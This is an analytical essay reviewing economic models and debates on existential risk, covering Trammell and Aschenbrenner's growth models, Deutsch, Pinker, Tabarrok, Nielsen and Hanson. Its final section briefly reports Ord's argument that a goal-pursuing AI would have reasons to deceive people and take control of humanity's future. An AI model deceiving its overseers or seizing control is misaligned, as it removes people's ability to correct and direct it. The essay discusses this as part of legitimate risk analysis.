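Spending on reducing existential risk has so far moved in the right direction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite the historian Thomas Moynihan's finding that three centuries ago the concept of humanity destroying itself essentially did not exist, so presumably nobody spent anything on preventing it. By 2020, on Ord's estimate, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the income people give up when regulations block risky activities, and much of the work against smaller disasters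 that also helps prevent the largest. Still, $100 million was only about a millionth of world output, so spending could grow much more.

Effort has to grow faster than the danger, though. If the underlying danger triples every century while better protection halves the share that gets through, the hazard rate still rises by half every century. People also need to know what to work on. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, gives a discouraging example of a well-known danger in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all gave warning that a new disease could spread quickly, yet many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity when COVID-19 arrived. Future effort will probably do more against anticipated technologies, such as engineered pathogens, than against those nobody has described.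 General preparations such as food stores would help with both, but they are a small part of what people mean by safety work.

### Spending less time in danger

The most developed case for a time of perils comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first drafts of *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019 and 2020, and the economist Philip Trammell joined him for later versions. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) agree with Thorstad that people had defended the time-of-perils hypothesis "surprisingly little". Their argument has several parts, and the first does not assume that anyone tries to reduce the risk.

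Let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology, A, and call it r(A). Let s(A) be the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level. Crossing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/s(A), and the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ r(A) / s(A) dA

If technology keeps advancing, it passes through every level once. Faster progress means less time at each level, so every level adds less to X.

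Suppose humanity must pass through three levels, each lasting a century, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 per century, and is safe afterwards. Then X is 0.4, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If humanity moves through the levels twice as fast, each lasts fifty years, X is 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%.

| Pace of progress | Chance of surviving the first century | Chance of surviving for good |
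|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 67% |
| Double | 86% | 82% |
| Half | 90% | 45% |
| Stops at the first level | 90% | 0% |

If progress runs at double speed, the first century is more dangerous because people reach the second level halfway through it. People living then might reasonably conclude that faster progress was making things worse. In the slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth". For the first hundred years, stopping at the first level feels as safe as normal progress, but after four centuries it has added as much risk as going through all the levels would have.

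The example assumes that the third level leads to safety. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the chance of permanent survival is normally zero however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up cannot reduce that chance in that case, and that a large enough permanent speed-up might raise it above zero.

But people may also care about how long humanity lasts, which can reverse the answer. If humanity stays at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.1 per century, it lasts ten centuries on average, compared with five at a hazard of 0.2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases. So someone who thinks that danger keeps rising with power still has a reason to slow down, even though slowing down can only delay the catastrophe.

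The argument also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while protection improves with time at a pace that research doesn't change. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time, X, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and habits of caution may well improve in this way.

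### A richer society may buy more safety

To explain why the hazard rate should fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrow an idea from the study of pollution. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Economists call this inverted U an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality.

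Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this idea to existential risk with a model in which society divides research and production between consumption and safety. Consumption raises the hazard rate and safety goods lower it. Under moderate assumptions, the hazard rate rises and then falls, and faster growth increases the danger at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. A 2019 draft allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns. *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, makes the same case without mathematics, arguing that a society that stops growing at a dangerous level stays there until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroys it.

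The 2024 version has a simpler model. Technology grows at a constant rate, and A now also measures the most that people could consume. They choose to consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. Consumption is C = A·x, and the hazard rate is

r = c · A^α · x^β

Here c is a constant, α measures how fast the hazard rate rises with technology without restraint, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

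A planner chooses x at each moment to get the most well-being over time, giving less weight to later well-being. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they would be protecting is worth less than it will be later. The best policy is then to give up no consumption, so the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while those lives become more valuable. At some point it becomes worth giving up consumption for safety, and after that the hazard rate falls.

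Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of permanent survival depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value to them of another dollar by about 65%. Permanent survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is less than 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. If it is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is still too slow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies in support of a value above 1. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard economic models imply that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth, which seems consistent with the data.

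Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5 and growth at 2% a year, and choose the other values so that the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 2049. In this simulation, the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. The peak date isn't a forecast, since they chose it partly to make the graph clear.

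After the peak, the hazard rate falls slowly, in the long run by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A 65% chance of survival means that X is about 0.43. The years up to the peak in 2049 account for only about 0.03 of that, so more than nine tenths of the remaining danger would come afterwards. If all technologies jumped ahead ten years today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. That would matter a great deal if the future is long, but it is a small gain for a decade of progress.

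### The assumption that decides whether risk falls

The curve turns downwards only because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. This means that a society would become safer if it kept its consumption the same and put all the gains from new technology into safety. If β were smaller than α, even that would not be enough, and people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

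Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model several futures with artificial intelligence that can do all economically valuable work. In one of them, they get the opposite result because the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption and growth brings no offsetting increase in safety. When consumption grows at a steady rate, both its logarithm and the hazard rate rise linearly. If the hazard rate were 0.1 in the first century, 0.2 in the second and so on, X would reach 5.5 after ten centuries, leaving a survival chance of 0.4%.

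Both pairs of economists value safety highly. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop such an AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The two pairs disagree about whether the output from growth can be used to reduce the danger that growth creates. If x is fixed at 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, so that nobody gives anything up, the hazard rate also rises forever.

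According to *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils. He objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. A society could consume less and still develop a dangerous virus. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's argument, wrote that the 2020 result also seemed to depend on the assumptions that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so quickly.

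Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in a footnote to the 2024 paper, that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They have a point, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly for any given x. But x is the fraction of possible output that people consume, C/A, and putting this into the formula gives

r = c · C^β / A^(β − α)

When β is greater than α, better technology lowers the hazard rate if total consumption stays the same. So the model still allows technology to raise the danger only while people consume enough of the gains. Thorstad's doubt can then become a doubt that β is greater than α.

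The assumption looks reasonable for some dangers, since a richer world can monitor sewage for new diseases and build vaccine factories. It looks much less reasonable for Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, which are by definition hard to defend against. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption mainly by arguing that if it is false, disaster comes however fast technology advances, so the speed doesn't affect whether humanity survives permanently. That may be a reason to plan as though the assumption were true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

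The curve has some historical support. The Australian Treasury lecture mentions that early cities and factories raised death rates before prosperity made life safer. But people could see the smoke and count the deaths, and they had many chances to get sanitation right. An existential catastrophe might come with few visible warnings, and people would not get a second chance to prevent it.

### Danger from the act of inventing

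All of the models above treat danger as a state risk, which builds up the longer humanity stays in a dangerous state. In Bostrom's urn model, the danger comes from each draw, which represents a new discovery. If humanity is going to make the same series of dangerous experiments, making them sooner doesn't obviously change the total risk.

To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Suppose developing some set of technologies adds 0.2 to X at the present pace, for an 82% chance of survival. At double the pace, the work takes half as long. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate doubles during that time, so X is still 0.2. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, where the total risk depends only on the number of times the trigger is pulled. If ζ is 2, the hazard rate quadruples, X rises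 to 0.4, and the chance of survival falls to 67%. Risk is then convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that it rises more than proportionally. This could happen if researchers working in parallel have no time to learn from one another's near misses. If ζ is less than 1, going faster lowers X.

Policy can make speed less harmful. When more experiments run at once, each dollar of monitoring covers more of them, so spending more on it becomes worthwhile. Once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is always more than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that this works for sewage monitoring, which can detect leaks from any number of laboratories, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. It also doesn't apply until society begins to make those sacrifices,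 which in their simulation is still more than twenty years away.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025) considers the two kinds of risk together. Besides asking whether an acceleration is safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk. They criticise earlier studies for assuming that a society that stops developing is perfectly safe. They find that the risk-minimising rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

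A simple calculation shows what this does and doesn't settle. Take the three levels from before, which add 0.4 to X at the present pace, and add a transition risk of b with ζ equal to 2. If people go s times as fast, the total is

X = 0.4/s + b·s

The best pace, as a multiple of the present one, is the square root of 0.4/b, so humanity should go twice as fast as it does now if b is 0.1 and half as fast if b is 1.6. Stopping is never best, because the first term then grows without limit. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the December paper, concludes that caution should mean steering progress rather than slowing it. That goes too far, because the best growth rate may be above zero and still well below the present one.

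It is hard to know which case we are in, because the largest named dangers on Ord's list include both state risks and transition risks. An engineered pandemic remains possible for as long as people have the means to make one, so that danger is largely a state risk. The first AI able to escape human control looks more like a transition risk.

In either case, how people use the extra time matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to a single AI laboratory. Going slower adds months of exposure to existing models and by itself leaves the danger of each new step unchanged. But in one scenario, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. The chance of irreversibly losing control of AI then falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive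 enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. The 75% comes from the judgment of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so these figures are illustrations of a mechanism, not measurements.

This result is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because they consider speeding up or slowing down everything together, while Gan considers delaying only the dangerous work as protective work continues, a small example of differential technological development.

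### What the planner has to know

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, one planner chooses the level of restraint for the whole world. This planner need not be especially far-sighted. The simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, so well-being a century away counts for about 14% as much as well-being now. But the planner knows how much danger each technology brings and how much each sacrifice would reduce it, acts on that knowledge at the right moment, and faces no rival who might refuse to comply.

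Real decisions are unlikely to look like this. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh points out that people not yet born can't vote or pay for their own protection, that each country has a reason to let others bear the cost, and that companies keep more of the profit from new capabilities than from making them safe. He cites calculations by Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, or more than $1 trillion worldwide, is worthwhile even without counting any benefit to future generations. Even if spending on all existential risks was a hundred times Ord's figure of $100 million, 1% of world GDP would still be about a hundred times as much.

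Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from the best even for people who discount the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Their simulation is of little use for judging how badly policy is failing today, because in it the best policy before 2049 is to spend nothing on safety. They call this a potentially unappealing feature of the simple formula, and changing the formula removes it without altering the long-run decline in risk.

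They also warn readers not to take the paper as an argument against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely by leading them to impose strict regulation on dangerous technology sooner. Someone who wants rapid growth but expects governments never to restrict anything can't use that part of the argument.

The assumption that the planner has this knowledge is even stronger for unforeseen risks. Nobody can decide how much to sacrifice for protection against a technology that nobody has imagined, and wealth alone won't reveal which research is dangerous. The argument about time is less affected by this problem. An unnoticed state risk adds to X for as long as people remain at that level of technology, so leaving sooner would help if the next level is safer. But the people making the choice couldn't check whether it is.

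## The view that power brings its own protection

In the growth models, society becomes safer because a planner knows which technologies are dangerous and how to restrain them. Some optimists think nobody needs this knowledge in advance. They expect a free and inventive society to discover what it needs as problems arise, so that the same growth of knowledge that creates dangers also provides the means to survive them.

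### Problems and knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general argument for this. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge, and that when people try to improve things and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". He told the journalist John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that only the laws of physics put insurmountable obstacles in the way of creating knowledge. He therefore considers deliberate control of the climate, which von Neumann feared, to be essential and a higher priority than cutting emissions.

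Deutsch also thinks forecasts of doom rest on a mistake. He separates prediction, which is based on what people know today, from prophecy, which fails to allow for what they will know later, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* (2023), he imagines asking somebody in 1900 what knowledge would provide all the electricity people wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. On this view, a pessimist who says some future problem will defeat humanity is claiming to know that nobody will make a discovery of that kind.

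But the same properties of uranium made the atomic bomb possible, and nobody in 1900 foresaw that either. If people can't know what they will discover, they can't know that the discoveries will be mainly protective. The point about physics also applies to dangers. If physics permits a cheap way of killing everyone, only ignorance prevents it, just as only ignorance prevents a cheap defence against every disease if physics permits one.

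Very few people want to destroy civilization, which is one reason to expect protection to win. Deutsch guesses that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That would be about 80 people in today's world, compared with the 8,000 or more in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Both figures are guesses, and the gap between them matters much less if a single attacker is enough to destroy civilization. Deutsch still believes that "enemies of civilisation" pose a serious danger, and he objects to moratoria on research because such people would ignore them. But he and the psychologist Steven Pinker both accept that there might be a case for restricting gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them.

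A problem can be soluble and still kill everyone before anybody solves it. Deutsch points out that before our ancestors learned to make fire, people must have died of exposure while lying on top of the materials for a fire that would have saved them. He concludes that the deeper cause of death was ignorance, not the weather. That seems right, but other people survived, and eventually some of them learned to make fire. Deutsch's account of progress relies on learning from mistakes, and extinction would leave nobody to learn. If humanity had a 99% chance of solving each potentially fatal problem in time, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. Better knowledge might raise the 99% with each new problem, but showing that problems are soluble doesn't show that it will.

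People may also know the answer and fail to use it. When Deutsch debated Rees in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics.

Deutsch thinks the real probability of doom can't be known. In the 2023 dialogue, he complains that anyone who offers even one in a million has already lost the argument, because the other side will say that this is far too high for the end of the human race. His complaint is fair when applied to people who treat any tiny number as decisive, but governments still have to decide whether to allow dangerous experiments, and refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make it small. Pinker is more willing to put numbers on his beliefs, though he agrees that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may just be picking numbers at random.

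### The record of failed alarms

Pinker provides most of the historical evidence for optimism. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he observes that nuclear terrorism has never happened, despite forty years of expert predictions, and that the world has reduced its nuclear stockpiles by 85%. In an essay adapted from the book, he adds that forecasts of mass starvation failed because people choose to have fewer children as they escape poverty and illiteracy. Forecasts of exhausted resources failed, he argues, because prices rise when a resource becomes scarce, which encourages people to use less of it or find a substitute.

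In these examples, wealth and knowledge did bring safety without a central plan. But shortages develop gradually, and rising prices reward anyone who relieves them. No price rewards people for protecting against a weapon that hasn't been discovered, so this evidence applies better to slow, visible dangers than to black balls.

Pinker's main example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and computer scientists warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker's best evidence that the danger was exaggerated is that many countries and small businesses did not prepare and had no problems either.

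The existential risk scholar Émile Torres disputes this account in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), pointing out that the *New York Times* article Pinker cites calls some of the concerns legitimate. The accompanying video mentions a US Senate report which found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30%. Pinker's comparison with those who didn't prepare is still some evidence, but it isn't a clean test, because they may have been using software that somebody else had repaired.

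We can learn almost nothing from failed predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. The record on smaller disasters is more informative, and it suggests that experts exaggerate some dangers. But in the first part of the critique, Torres notes that warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which averted a disaster. Pinker also counts this as a success. A tally of disasters that never happened therefore includes both false alarms and warnings that people acted on.

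Pinker also argues that alarm does harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. Exotic scenarios may distract people from climate change and nuclear war, or persuade them that nothing is worth doing. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. These are good reasons for caution about raising the alarm, but as Pinker says, people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

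His boldest claim is that technology has made this a "uniquely safe" era, because our ancestors could do nothing about asteroids or supervolcanoes. Technology has made us safer from natural risks, but those were already small. By Ord's estimates, nuclear war alone is now a greater danger than asteroids and supervolcanoes together.

The protection is also less complete than Pinker suggests. He writes that NASA has "figured out" how to cool a supervolcano by pumping water into it. Torres replies that the plan was a thought experiment, that nobody could do it now or in the foreseeable future, and that the water might trigger an eruption.

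Several of Torres's other complaints concern quotations. Pinker quotes the writer Eric Zencey on how seductive apocalyptic thinking is. Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he believes an ecological apocalypse is a real danger. Pinker also took the phrase "humanity is screwed" from a review of a book about nuclear weapons and used it to introduce a general discussion of fatalism. He replies in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) that these were apt sayings and that he never claimed their authors agreed with him. The mathematician Olle Häggström sides with Torres in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019) and argues that the chapter's scholarship is bad throughout. Pinker's reply deals reasonably well with the quotations, which his argument doesn't need. Torres's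 points about Y2K and supervolcanoes are more damaging because Pinker uses both as evidence.

### An antidote for every danger

Neither Deutsch nor Pinker explains in detail why protection should arrive before disaster. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, tries to do so in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), using Bostrom's urn. He argues that the draws are not independent, because one invention can change how dangerous another is, and a dangerous invention creates no vulnerability if the protection against it comes first. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or a genetically strengthened immune system might each make an engineered virus manageable. Against nuclear bombs that are easy to make, he suggests blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles powered by nuclear explosions, which would let people live far apart.

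His simplest case is an urn with two balls, one black and one white, where the white ball is the antidote to the black one. Suppose each century of human existence is worth one unit. If people draw nothing, they stay at their present level until nature destroys them, say after 10,000 centuries, for a total of 10,000 units. If they draw one ball at a time, they have a 50% chance of drawing the black one first and dying, and otherwise they have an endless future. The expected total therefore grows by half a unit per century and passes 10,000 units after 20,000 centuries. If they draw both balls together, they are safe.

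The calculation favours drawing balls even one at a time, but only if we accept a 50% chance of killing everyone now alive and assume that survivors face no further risk. The example also exaggerates the benefit of drawing several balls at once, because its urn holds only two. If the urn instead held 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people drew ten at a time, the two would have only a one in eleven chance of coming out together. The chance of the black ball coming out before its antidote would be about 45%, compared with 50% when drawing one at a time.

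More dangers make the problem much worse. If there are ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing every antidote before its danger. So if each black ball kills as soon as it appears, humanity is almost certainly lost even though every danger has an antidote. Tabarrok's argument therefore depends on people having some time to respond.

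He argues that faster progress shortens the gap between a dangerous technology and its antidote. Suppose the technology is 10 years away and the antidote 30. If all research goes twice as fast, they arrive in 5 and 15 years, so the gap shrinks from 20 years to 10. With a 1% annual risk during the gap, the chance of surviving it rises from 82% to 90%. This applies the earlier argument about spending less time in danger to a single pair of inventions.

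Commenters on Tabarrok's essay replied that discovering an antidote is different from having it in use. One of his examples is terraforming, or altering a planet on a large scale, which would be less dangerous once people lived on many planets. But even if the technology for settling space arrived at the same time, somebody could misuse terraforming before anyone had built a self-sufficient settlement. One commenter argued that a weapon may need to work only once, in one place, while the protection has to work everywhere all the time, but conceded that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

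Suppose that making and distributing the antidote takes another 20 years, however fast research goes. The danger then lasts 40 years at the normal pace of research, and the chance of survival is 67%. Doubling that pace shortens the danger to 30 years and raises the chance to 74%. Even if the antidote were discovered on the same day as the danger, the chance would be only 82%. After a certain point, factories, training and public trust matter more than faster research.

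Tabarrok answers that relative cost is what matters. If a virus costs $5 per infection, countering it might take vaccines at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents. He is willing to define an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both appear at once. This definition meets the objection, but it makes the premise much stronger, since every danger must now have an antidote that people can use almost immediately. Cost per infection is also a poor measure for a virus that spreads by itself, because the attacker pays only for the first few infections while the defenders pay for every dose.

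Tabarrok gives two reasons for thinking that every danger has an antidote. The first is that harmless inventions outnumber ruinous ones, he estimates by at least 500 million to one, so there are many possible antidotes. But a large number of harmless inventions is weak evidence that any of them stops a particular danger, just as a large pharmacy may have nothing for a particular disease. The second is that if technological maturity is stable, something must have neutralized every dangerous technology by then. This argument is valid, but anyone who doubts that every danger has an antidote will also doubt that technological maturity is stable.

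Some of the dangers already described look like exceptions, such as Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, or an experiment that destroys the planet the first time anyone tries it. For some technologies, the only antidote may be to stop people from developing or using them. Since Bostrom's urn also contains ways of organising society, the antidote could be the policing that Tabarrok opposes. Tabarrok admits that he can't disprove the view that some technology is incompatible with civilization in every context.

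His own arithmetic shows how much depends on this premise. He estimates that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions. For survival so far to be more likely than not, each batch of 100,000 must have been at least 99.97% safe on the lower estimate, or 99.993% on the higher. He then supposes that in 200 years people will be making 3 billion inventions a year. Even at 99.993% per batch, they would have only a 12% chance of surviving a single year. This is a limit, not a forecast, but it means that a long record of harmless invention doesn't show that very fast invention would be safe without some further protection.

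### Friendly or vulnerable

Much of this optimism assumes what Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen deliberately avoids making it the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, because he thinks there is a continuum of positions between the two.

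The two hypotheses can both be true, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much lower than Nielsen's, which is the end of civilization. A world that was almost certain to lose a fifth of its population and then recover would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's. Some of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists may come from this difference in thresholds.

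Nielsen considers whether the world is friendly or vulnerable a "fundamental crux" because the answer determines how society should treat basic science. In a friendly world, people can pursue every kind of research and ban harmful products such as asbestos and leaded petrol once the damage becomes clear. In a vulnerable world, that policy would eventually be fatal, because the first clear sign of damage might be the catastrophe itself. Nielsen implicitly assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly. He thinks this made sense when even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but the science of the past hundred years has led him to doubt it. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat friendliness as obvious and refuse to discuss it, which lets them keep the established position without defending it.

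A good defence of this view would explain why greater power should also bring protection. Tabarrok sketches one possible explanation, which is that the conservation of energy might ensure that any technology cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilization is also cheap and powerful enough to build a much tougher one. He doesn't claim that this is true, and says that nobody has confirmed a theory of this sort. It seems unlikely to work for germs, which need almost no energy from the attacker because they get the energy to grow from their victims.

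Nielsen's crux explains only part of the dispute. Tabarrok supposes for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, and still opposes the global surveillance that Bostrom considers. He argues that a state able to watch everyone would have to crush dissent to keep its power, and might block useful inventions that threatened its position. It would also want advanced weapons and artificial intelligence for itself. He cites the Khmer Rouge, who executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population, as evidence of what governments can do to their own people. Some readers objected that he exaggerates how far Bostrom recommends such a state, and they have a point, since Bostrom presents its protective value as one consideration to weigh against others. But Tabarrok's main point still holds that, even if the world is vulnerable, a particular safeguard may be more dangerous than the threat it is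 meant to prevent.

Narrower controls can also go wrong. Tabarrok's example is laser enrichment of uranium, which could supply both power stations and bombs. A ban might stop companies that want to generate electricity but not North Korea, leaving the technology mainly to the most dangerous users.

### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the vulnerable world hypothesis, though he does not claim that the world is friendly. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common belief that technology is steadily enabling small groups to do more damage. He says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He also quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rises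 steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons score about the same per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

That is a useful check on Joy's prediction that knowledge alone would soon be enough for mass destruction. Pinker also argues in the 2023 dialogue that more sophisticated technologies take more people to create, so a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat every company and government. But people can use a technology they didn't create. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that someone who steals a nuclear weapon doesn't have to pay for its development. And a flat trend is evidence against a danger that grows gradually, but not against one that arrives all at once. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, for example, a graph of fire damage would have stayed at zero until the sands caught fire.

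Hanson's other objections concern how people reason about extreme cases. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them already well known. Hanson replies that someone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance should look just as hard for unfamiliar drawbacks. He also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", and suspects that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely ones that call for less.

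He also thinks that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the response to fears about nanotechnology. He would prefer to improve governance itself, so that society gets more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks. He is closer to Bostrom than to Deutsch in treating protection as something that people have to build deliberately and may fail to build.

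## The view that artificial intelligence outweighs the unknown

Some people expect that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans would either protect humanity from most later dangers or end human control over the future. If so, this one anticipated technology would matter more than all unforeseen technologies combined.

### Who controls the future

In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens extrapolates from known risks to worse unknown ones. The only objection he finds compelling is that AI matters more than unknown technologies. He reasons that intelligence gave humans their dominance over the world's resources, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could gain control over humanity. Unknown technologies arguably can't do the same, because they don't change who controls the future. A powerful and friendly AI might instead fix every existential risk that people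 create and even some natural ones.

If superintelligent AI goes badly, humanity will have no future left for unforeseen inventions to threaten, and if it goes well, it can foresee and prevent them. Either way, unforeseen inventions are a serious danger only until superintelligence arrives. If Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks is spread evenly over the century and superintelligence is twenty years away, the chance that they cause a catastrophe before then is only about 0.7%.

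Ord explains his much higher figure for AI in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He multiplies a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future, which gives one in ten. He says such an AI might keep people alive for its own purposes rather than kill everyone, but their potential would still be gone.

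Koehler raised a good objection to Ord's view that uncertainty about AI is a reason for worry. People are most uncertain about the things they haven't thought of yet, so by that reasoning those should worry them most. Ord replied that he also relies on the analogy with human dominance and on arguments that an AI pursuing goals would have reasons to deceive people and take control. Without these he would be "a lot less concerned". He would also worry less about a system that only answered questions, if nobody could or would turn it into an agent.

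The specific arguments about AI risk explain why someone would work on AI before working on the unknown. They are weaker evidence that AI is the larger risk, since nobody can give a specific argument about a technology that nobody has described. The threat a hostile AI poses to human control of the future doesn't settle the comparison either, because an unforeseen weapon that killed everyone would end that control just as completely.

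Dickens also has doubts about whether AI would protect us from other technologies, because future technology might bring dangers that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee or mitigate. To guard against Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, even an AI might have to rely on the policing that Tabarrok fears.

### A century of research in a decade

The most important reply is that AI may make the unforeseen risks arrive sooner. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

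The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the research capacity of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, because developers were using more computing power, finding more efficient methods and running more copies. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI can do only a small part of the work. But once AI systems together match the world's human researchers, total effort begins to grow at nearly the AI rate.

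More effort doesn't bring progress in equal proportion. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4, which reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

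To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort (S) must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 22. To keep up that pace for ten years, it must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end. In the conservative scenario, where training runs stop getting bigger and AI doesn't speed up its own development, effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, that multiplies it by about ten million, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

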